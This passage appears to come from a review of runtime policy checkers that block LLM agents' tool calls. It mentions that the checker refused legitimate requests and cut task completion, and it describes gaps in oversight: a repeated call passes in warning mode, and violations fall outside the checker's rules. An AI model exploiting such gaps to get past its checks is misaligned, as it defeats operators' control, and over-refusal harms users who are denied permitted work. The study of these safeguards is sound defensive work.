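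When the checker from *Policy-Verified Self-Training* blocked calls, no attack on the untrained agent succeeded. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 32.2% overall and from 33.3% to 19.0% in travel, partly because the checker refused legitimate requests. After training, the checker blocked calls in 8.8% of trajectories, down from 39.2%. Training and blocking therefore work well together, but if both use the same checker, both miss any violations its rules don't cover.

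The effect of blocking a call also depends on what the agent can do next. Elkoussy and Perez tested two blocking modes. Blocking the call with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models, while ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four of the seven. The warning mode lets the same call through if the agent repeats it, which is acceptable for an arithmetic tool but not for a payment. A refund tool should keep refusing and offer a transfer to a colleague, who can also correct a false alarm.

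A block works only for rules that the checker can evaluate before the call. It can stop a payment made without prior verification, but it can't enforce a rule that the agent must log a reason code later, because the agent can still comply until the call ends.
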